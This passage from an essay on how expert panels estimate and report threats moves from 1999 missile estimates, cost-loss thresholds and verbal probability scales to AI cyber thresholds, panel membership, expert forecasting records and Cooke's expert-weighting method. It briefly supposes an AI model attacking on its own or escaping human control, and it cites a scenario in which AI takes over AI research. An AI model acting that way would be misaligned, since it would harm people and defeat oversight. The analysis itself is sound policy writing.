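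The table shows the main judgments on three countries. A "light" payload meant enough for a chemical or biological weapon, and a "heavy" one meant several hundred kilograms, enough for an early nuclear weapon.

| Country | What it *could* do | What analysts thought *likely* |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong 1 into an ICBM with a light payload; test the larger Taepo Dong 2 at any time | A Taepo Dong 2 test in 1999, unless delayed for political reasons; conversion of the smaller missile unlikely |
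| Iran | Test an ICBM with a light payload in the next few years, or a heavy one in 2005–2010 with Russian help | Views ranged from a likely test before 2010 to less than an even chance by 2015 |
| Iraq | Test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years if it began at once, or a heavy one in 2005–2010, depending on foreign help | Views ranged from a likely test before 2015 to an unlikely one; most analysts thought it unlikely |

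Someone who read only the middle column would have expected an Iraqi missile within a few years, while most analysts expected none before 2015.

In the preface, the National Intelligence Council noted that "some analysts" who worked on the estimate objected to featuring what countries "could" build so prominently, because they thought it lent too much credibility to developments that might prove implausible. The council did not say who these analysts were or how many. Thielmann later made a similar complaint about the order of the findings. The agencies said what Iraq could do "in a few years" before giving the more likely dates, and he thought readers would remember the first statement and miss the second.

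Spencer, by contrast, thought the agencies had still left out too much, such as the possibility that North Korea might ship a missile to Iran or Pakistan and test it there. Such a test was possible, but writers who must report whatever is possible can always add another scenario, and have no reason to stop until they run out of time or ideas.

Cirincione, who directed the non-proliferation project at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued that the agencies had also changed how they assessed the threat in two other ways. They now counted a missile that could reach any part of the 50 states, which cut the required range by about 5,000 kilometres. They also dated the threat from a missile's first test instead of its deployment, which they had expected about five years after the test. He thought these changes and the "could" standard explained almost all the difference from earlier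 estimates.

Both of those changes were defensible. Alaska and Hawaii belong to the United States, and a government might use a missile to threaten Washington after a single successful test. But a senator who compared the 1995 and 1999 estimates could easily have concluded that foreign engineers had made rapid progress. A panel that adopts a new standard should therefore also work out what the previous estimate would have been under it, so that readers can tell how much of the difference reflects a change in the danger.

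The "likely" column also had faults. The agencies assumed no significant political change, and they expected the North Korean test "unless delayed for political reasons". Within weeks, North Korea announced a pause in testing. If a test had an 80% chance without a political delay, and there was a 50% chance of a delay, the overall probability of a test would be 40%. Readers need the 40% figure because it includes the chance that the government would delay the test.

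Analysts can overstate a threat under a likelihood standard too. Most thought Iran was likely to test an ICBM by the end of 2015, but it did not. The advantage of a likelihood standard is that anyone can now see this judgment was wrong, whereas the claim that Iran *could* have tested an ICBM is as hard to refute today as it was in 1999. The agencies did not return to their old practice, and the National Intelligence Council's 2001 estimate again projected both possible and likely threats.

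### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution against an attack costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Without it, the government loses L with probability *p*, an average loss of *p* × L. The precaution is worth buying when *p* × L is greater than C, or equivalently when *p* is greater than C/L. Meteorologists have long used this rule to work out when a farmer should protect a crop against a forecast frost.

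If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 5%. At that threshold, two panels can lead a minister to make opposite mistakes.

| | What the panel believes | True average loss without the precaution | What the panel reports | What the minister does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 3% | 0.6 | 10%, "to be safe" | Spends 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.6 |
| Second panel | 8% | 1.6 | "No evidence of a threat" | Saves 1 and accepts an average loss of 1.6 |

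The first panel's members raised their figure because an attack would be terrible. But the minister had already allowed for that by setting L at 20, so the severity of the attack is counted twice. The second panel's statement may be literally true, if its members had no intercepted message or captured weapon to point to, but the minister will still read it as a probability close to zero.

A padded figure is even less useful when several people rely on it. A hospital that can protect itself cheaply might act if the probability is at least 1%, while a ministry considering an expensive national programme might wait until it reaches 30%. If the panel reports its honest estimate of 3%, the hospital can see that it should act and the ministry can see that it shouldn't. The panel can't choose one "safe" figure for both because it doesn't know their costs, and it usually doesn't know everyone who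 will read the report.

The rule is a simplification. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. A government that could not recover from a very large loss may reasonably act below the threshold. If it can wait a year without much added danger, it may do better to spend a little on finding out more. These adjustments are a reason to give the minister an undistorted probability, because they depend on costs and values that the panel has no special authority to judge.

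### How readers interpret words for probability

Most panels give their probabilities in words, and members can agree on the words while meaning different odds. In March 1951, Sherman Kent, who helped to found the American system of National Intelligence Estimates, wrote with his colleagues that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

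Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that tied a few phrases to numbers. Others, whom he called the "poets", objected that it gave language a false precision. The agencies did not formally adopt the scale in his time, but they have since adopted a similar one. The table compares Kent's scale with the one that a 2015 directive sets for American intelligence analysts.

| Current term | Probability | Kent's nearest term | Probability |
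|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

A minister with a threshold of 5% should act on an attack that analysts call "unlikely", and even on most that they call "very unlikely". In ordinary speech, both phrases suggest that no action is needed. The scale also stops at 1%. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution against it, the threshold is 0.1%, and analysts can't use the scale to say whether a probability is above or below that.

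The current scale does not include "could" or "possible", and there is good evidence that readers disagree about what each means. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials from the same period. He asked them to assign a percentage to each of 41 expressions, and counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. There was a consensus on "probably", which 90% of analysts put close to 75%, but not on "could" or "possibly". Answers for "possibly" ranged mainly from 10% to 80%, and those for "serious possibility" from 25% to 95%.

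The most common answer for both "could" and "possibly" was 50%. If readers of the 1999 estimate took "Iraq could test an ICBM" to mean an even chance, they had a far higher figure in mind than most of the analysts. But some of the 50% answers may have meant "anywhere from 10 to 90%", because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. His survey was also informal, and people who disliked putting numbers on words may not have replied. Even so, it suggests that if a panel writes "could" to avoid giving a probability, many readers will supply their own, and the panel won't know what they assumed.

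Readers can misread probability terms even when a report defines them in a scale at the front. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC climate reports. They tended to place the IPCC's probability terms closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Their readings were closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared next to the terms in each sentence.

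A 2018 study also answers the poets' objection about false precision. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took a very large set of numerical forecasts about world events and rounded them to the steps of verbal scales like the one above. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters, so the extra precision was informative. Most of the questions covered months rather than decades, so the study gives weaker support for using exact figures on distant or unprecedented dangers.

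### When an AI developer "cannot rule out" a danger

AI companies use the possibility standard in their own safety rules. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

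On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet it.

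Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the company has to show that a danger doesn't exist, whereas normally somebody has to show that it does. That makes sense as a rule for deciding when to add safeguards, since a few weeks of extra security do much less harm than a serious attack. But an outsider learns very little from the phrase about how likely the danger is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. It runs a test that a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to about 77%. If it fails, the probability falls to about 9%. The company could truthfully write "we cannot rule it out" after either result.

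OpenAI's August warning looks justified, at least by the company's own later assessment. But someone who read it on 7 August couldn't tell whether OpenAI's staff thought the chance was 10% or 90%, and a hospital deciding whether to bring forward a costly security upgrade would have wanted to know.

Companies sometimes treat a threshold as reached without concluding that it has been. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical, as a precaution. These were decisions about safeguards, and a panel that counted them as two findings of dangerous capability would mistake the companies' caution for evidence. If its members then added their own caution, the stakes would count twice,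 as they did for the first panel in the example.

Even a confirmed capability is only part of a threat. OpenAI judged that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September. Suppose a panel is 90% sure that a model has the ability, sees a 10% chance that criminals get full use of it within a year, and gives a resulting attack on hospitals a 50% chance of doing serious damage. The probability of that damage is 4.5%, slightly below the minister's threshold even though the model very likely has the capability. The panel would still have to estimate the chance of the model attacking on its own.

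### The best argument for each standard

The possibility standard works best when nobody has good grounds for a probability. Kent disliked vague language, but he kept the word "possible" for this case. He wanted analysts to use it, without modifiers like "serious" or "remotely", when something was important but they could not estimate its odds, so that officials would prepare for it. He warned that the word would lose its effect if they used it for trivial matters.

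Much of the debate about catastrophic AI risk is about whether it is such a case. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to infer its odds from experience, and that no theory is good enough to derive them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, makes a related point by contrasting such odds with an engineer's estimate of how likely a bridge is to collapse. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that nobody can even list all the events that need a probability. It proposes constructing possible catastrophes first and then estimating their losses and probabilities. A panel that worked this way would apply the possibility standard first. Members who began by asking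 what was likely might never think of the route an attacker eventually took.

These are strong objections to a figure such as 7.3%, but the minister still has to choose. If she refuses to pay for a precaution with a 5% threshold, she is acting as though the probability were below 5%, even if nobody has written down a number. An expert who says that no estimate is possible leaves her to make one herself, with less knowledge. Many of the questions an AI panel faces are also much less unusual than extinction. Whether criminals will use AI agents to shut down a hospital within two years, for example, is closer to the questions that insurers and forecasters already answer.

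The likelihood standard lets a government compare dangers. Walpole told the senators that an attack on US territory with weapons of mass destruction was probably more likely to come by means other than a missile, because a ship or a truck was cheaper and more reliable. A government that knows only that missiles, ships and trucks could each carry a weapon has no reason to spend more on one than on another, and may spend most on the one described most vividly.

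Panels that use the likelihood standard most often go wrong by reporting only the outcome that is more likely than not. They then leave out a 10% chance of an attack, although it is twice the minister's threshold. Defenders of the possibility standard are right to object to this, but the panel can fix it by including the 10% estimate in its report.

### Reporting both, with numbers

A panel can satisfy both sides by making two separate statements about each danger. The first should describe what could happen, by what route and how soon. The second should give the probability that it will happen by a stated date, with a range if the evidence is poor. The agencies came close to this in 1999, but they put the alarming statements first and gave most of the probabilities in words. An entry on Iraq might have begun: "We put the chance that Iraq will test any ICBM by 2015 at 20%. If it began work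 now, it could test one with a light payload in a few years, but we put the chance of that at 3%." These figures are invented. The agencies' real ones may have been quite different, but readers can't tell because the agencies didn't print them.

Where evidence is very thin, reporting two numbers may be more honest than reporting one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends reporting "Belief", the probability that the evidence positively supports, and "Plausibility", which is 100% minus the probability that the evidence counts against. For a die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three hidden sides, the Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. Plausibility is in effect a numerical version of "cannot rule out", and the gap between the two numbers shows how much the observer doesn't know.

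Such a range may be all a minister needs. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of an AI-enabled attack is above 5%. The precaution is worth buying if a panel puts the chance between 8% and 40%, but not if the panel puts it between 0.1% and 2%. If the range runs from 1% to 30%, the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the minister has good reason to pay for more evidence or to decide openly how much risk to accept.

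The panel should still estimate how large the harm would be, since that is a factual question and its members may know more about it than anyone else. The minister should decide how much that harm matters compared with the cost of preventing it. If the panel fears she will ignore a probability as small as 3%, it can print the break-even point beside it. At 3%, a precaution that works is worth buying if the loss it prevents is more than about 33 times its cost.

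## Who sits on the panel and how much each judgment should count

The probability a panel reports depends on who its members are and how it combines their answers. A sponsor can change that probability through either choice, even if every member answers honestly. For example, the average estimate of the ten imaginary specialists rose from 16.5% to 30% when only the three most worried got seats.

### Four ways to fill the seats

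When party leaders in Congress divide a commission's seats between them, the panel may be balanced by party but not by opinion about the danger. If leaders of both parties see AI mainly as a contest with China, they can fill every seat without appointing anyone who doubts that view.

An agency head usually knows the specialists in a field and can look for someone who understands, say, hospital networks. But the panel may be reviewing the agency's own work. The Gates panel's agreement with the 1995 missile estimate would have been more persuasive if the head of American intelligence hadn't chosen its members. A CIA director also agreed to Team B, though, so agency heads don't always get friendly reviewers.

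An open call brings in more candidates, but the applicants select themselves. A computer scientist who thinks fears about AI are silly, for example, is probably less willing than a worried one to spend three years on the UN's AI panel. To check for this, a sponsor could ask every applicant for a few probabilities, such as the chance that an AI-enabled attack will close a hospital for a week by 2028, and then choose qualified people whose answers differ.

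Allocating seats by region can make a report harder to dismiss, but it can also reduce the panel's inside knowledge. The UN's limit of two members per nationality leaves few seats for Americans, although the United States has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. But a threat also depends on how vulnerable the target is, and a member from Kenya or Peru may know things about hospital computers there that people in San Francisco don't.

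### When the best-informed people have the most at stake

An engineer who trains frontier models has seen results that outsiders will see months later, if at all. She may know that an impressive test score came from a lucky run, or that a dangerous ability turned up by accident. She may also own shares whose value depends on what the panel reports.

The EU requires the experts on its AI panel to be independent of AI developers. This protects the panel's reputation, but its members have to rely on what companies tell them about unreleased models. The Rumsfeld Commission compromised by taking advice from engineers at rocket manufacturers without giving them votes, and an AI panel could do the same. The drawback is that advisers answer the questions members think to ask, whereas a fellow member can interrupt when someone argues from a false assumption.

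If company employees do get votes, the panel can limit their effect by using the median (the middle estimate) instead of the average. Suppose all ten members privately think a danger is 20% likely, but three of them work for AI companies and report 5%. The average falls to 15.5%, while the median stays at 20%. The median would also stay at 20% with four such members, but would fall to 12.5% with five. Employees can still sway colleagues by what they say or leave out, and no method of combining estimates can remove that influence. The panel can at least publish the employees' median separately, so readers can see whether it differs from everyone else's.

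### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress gave the industry many more seats when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees named 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary named two, and the commerce secretary named one. The members chose Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chairman. He sat on the board of Google's parent company until June 2019.

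The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. Five of the 15 members therefore had close ties to four companies that sell cloud computing. For much of the time the commission existed, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Most of the remaining members were former officials, academics and technology investors.

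It is hard to tell how much of the commission's findings reflects expertise and how much, if any, reflects the companies' interests. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and urged Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Companies that rent out computing power would probably have received some of that money. But many people with no cloud business to protect held the same views, and the warning about China may yet prove right.

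The commissioners also did much of their early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in September 2019. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) argued that the commission had to open its meetings and release its records. According to EPIC, the public could not attend any plenary or working group meeting in the commission's first year.

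Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC twice. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he let the group proceed with its claims under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents that an agency already has. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), he held that the commission was also an advisory committee under the open-meetings law, which requires notice of future meetings. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported that this law covered the commission because its members were not federal employees.

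The commission scheduled its first public plenary for 20 July 2020 (EPIC, 2020), about eight months before its final report. The lawsuit let the public watch the commission's meetings but did not change who sat on the commission. The same law also requires a fair balance of views, and judges sometimes enforce that requirement. In October 2020, another judge in the same court ruled that a federal commission on policing had violated it because all the members came from law enforcement.

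### How well experts have forecast AI

The case for giving experts seats assumes that they make good estimates about AI. The best early test of this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months and in four stages in 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

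Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's staff scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 were about progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
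| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four mistakes are hardly independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them. The participants were not cautious about technology in general. The specialists' median forecast was that carbon capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the plants removed only 0.01 million.

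Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend. An AI panel should therefore calculate what the current trend implies before its members start deliberating, and explain any departure from it.

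The institute now also runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first results, from 339 experts, in a paper of the same name. Most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. So a small panel could get very different estimates depending on which of these experts it included.

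The median expert has underestimated progress on tests here too. In late 2025 the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 equalled about two problems, and a difference of three problems is little evidence for judging a panel.

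A second example is stronger because it uses a broader measure. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was 1.5 hours when the institute opened a survey in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. If the length keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate the UN panel reported, a model would reach eight hours within six to ten months of the May measurement.

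Other forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it did. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 members of the group graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the predictions with numbers had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments the scenario expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

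The authors graded their own work, but the result is easier to believe because it was unflattering. They had picked 2027 as the single most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not, so the scenario was somewhat faster than their median forecast. A panel that took its dates from *AI 2027* would still have overstated the speed of progress in 2025, while using the median expert's dates would have led it to understate that speed.

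### Test scores and harm

Neither result is much evidence about whether experts overstate the harm from AI. Biology provides the clearest evidence that the two kinds of forecast can err in opposite directions.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance of one killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

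These experts had expected AI to reach a test score at least five years later than it did. But knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use several AI models, some of which had no biosecurity safeguards. Over eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three main tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

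Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict those results.

| Success on all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

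This time the forecasters expected too much from AI, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. The survey included only 17 virologists, so their poor result may be partly chance. The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to five people in one group and four in the other. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they are very hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27%. AI did help participants with one task, growing human cells, which they did in less time and with fewer attempts. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may be more useful.

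The same kind of help made a large difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of difficult biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without it. A panel that converted this improvement directly into a higher chance of an epidemic would be assuming that laboratory skill improves as fast as written answers do.

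Forecasts of catastrophes remain almost untested. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known had practically no correlation with their views about long-term risk, so their scores gave little reason to favor the optimists or the pessimists. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

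Some forecasts of harm will be easier to check. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progresses slowly by 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The 2025 total was nearly $21 billion. The 2026 total will include a lot of ordinary fraud, but a panel that made such forecasts every year would have some track record on harm as well as on test scores.

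### Private estimates, shared reasons, revised estimates

If a chairman opens a meeting by putting the danger at about 30%, he will probably hear several estimates near 30%. Structured elicitation avoids this. Members first write down their estimates and reasons in private. An organiser then shows everyone the estimates and reasons, usually without names, so that a junior engineer's argument gets the same attention as a Nobel laureate's. After discussion, members revise their estimates in private, and the organiser combines them. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

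The first round shows how far members disagreed before they influenced one another. The discussion can reveal that two people have understood a question differently, or that one knows a fact the others don't. After the forecasters in the biology study learned the trial's results and saw each other's estimates, their forecasts of an epidemic fell within a much narrower range. The trial had given them new evidence, but when a group converges without new evidence, its members may be deferring to the majority. A panel should therefore publish the estimates from the first and last rounds side by side.

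The procedure can't make up for a badly chosen question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is in a different category from a million deaths, and a health minister would want separate figures for them.

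How the 18 figures combine is also unclear. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked more directly about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. Its median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62%, and the answers about timing imply roughly 15% by 2031. The two panels had different members and definitions of harm, and readers can't tell which difference mattered more.

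Even careful organisers can describe an answer wrongly. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as though it were the probability of rapid progress. These are different, because if everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would say so, the chance that most members would say so would be zero. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

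### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An organiser can give every member's final estimate equal weight, or give more weight to members who have shown they estimate well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the most widely used method for weighting members by how well they estimate. Scientists have used it to assess nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

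Cooke's method scores experts on test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the questions.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. If *M* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have, the organiser calculates

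2*M* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals.

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The organiser approximates this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also scores informativeness. For each question, the organiser adds up *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that the interval covers. An expert scores zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the whole range, and higher if she concentrates it in a small part. Her weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average informativeness score. The organiser can also give zero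 weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum, often 0.05.

Suppose a panel wants to know what percentage of a country's hospitals will lose at least a day of service to AI-enabled attacks over the next two years. Three experts first answer ten test questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
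| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 78% | 22% | 0 |
| Estimate for hospitals (5%, 50%, 95% points) | 2, 8, 20 | 1, 12, 40 | 55, 60, 65 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. He also gives by far the most alarming estimate. The panel can combine the three estimates in several ways.

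| | Median | 90% range | Chance that over half of hospitals are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three middle estimates | 27% | None | None |
| Equal weights | 18% | 2–64% | 34% |
| Performance weights | 9% | 2–38% | 3% |

The first row averages three numbers. The other two rows combine the experts' whole distributions, assuming each expert spreads probability evenly within an interval. A minister who would pay for a precaution at any probability above 5% would buy it based on the equal-weight result but not the weighted one. Her decision depends on whether C's poor score on ten test questions is a good reason to ignore his judgment about hospitals.

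Ten questions are also very few. If one more true value had fallen below A's range instead of in the interval above it, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31, and his weight from 78% to 58%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such differences and treat the score mainly as a way to separate acceptable experts from very poor ones like C.

### How well the method works on new questions

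Experts are often very poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The usual error is overconfidence, which a long career in a field evidently doesn't prevent.

A method that favors experts who did well on certain questions will look good on those same questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the result on the other 20%. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million tries.

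They also checked whether experts really differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by luck. The real panels' average calibration exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce this result in two or three.

This is strong evidence that skill differs, but the advantage of weighting is more limited than "42 of 49" suggests. Cooke and colleagues judged the winner by calibration multiplied by informativeness, the same product the method uses to set weights. The gain came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, average calibration was slightly worse with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. An engineer choosing between two designs may accept that trade, but a threat panel has more reason to hesitate, because a range that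 is too narrow may leave out the disaster the panel exists to consider.

An expert's weight can also depend heavily on which test questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, and each trial used 13 of those questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and seven of those eight had all the weight in some trials and none in others.

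An easier improvement is to ask experts for ranges and combine them with equal weights. In one American study of food safety, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' whole distributions gave medians close to 200, whether the weights were equal or based on performance. Across all 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues estimated that combining distributions improved on averaging the middle estimates by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights. They did not set aside any questions to test the performance weights in that comparison, so the 65% may be too high.

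### Finding test questions about new dangers

The main obstacle to using Cooke's method for AI is the shortage of good test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, on the same subject and in the same form as the real question. When the danger is new, organisers use questions about similar dangers. For example, experts estimating a parasite's effect on an oyster species it had only recently infected answered test questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected species.

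For some AI dangers, panel members can be tested on related questions that have known answers. A panel on biological weapons could have asked its members to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out, and a panel on cyber attacks could test its members against confidential counts of past break-ins. Such questions are much harder to find for the danger that an AI system escapes human control. Scores on programming tests would provide plenty of questions with answers, but the laboratory trial shows that skill at predicting scores may reveal little about skill at predicting harm. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, so giving them all the weight would have changed the estimate only slightly.

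Test scores don't reveal conflicts of interest. An employee of an AI company has no reason to shade her answer to a test question about last year's break-ins, so she may honestly earn a high weight that then applies to her answer on a question that affects her employer. A high score shows that she can estimate well, but the panel still needs her to disclose her interests.

The usual version of the method also works only for quantities, such as dates, costs and numbers of hospitals, so it doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035. A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but it needs many more test questions, and few people have used it. A panel could instead break the question into measurable parts and weight experts on the parts where it can find fair tests. For the other parts, it could weight experts equally and show how much the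 answer would change if one outlier, such as Expert C, turned out to be right.

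## What evidence the panel can see

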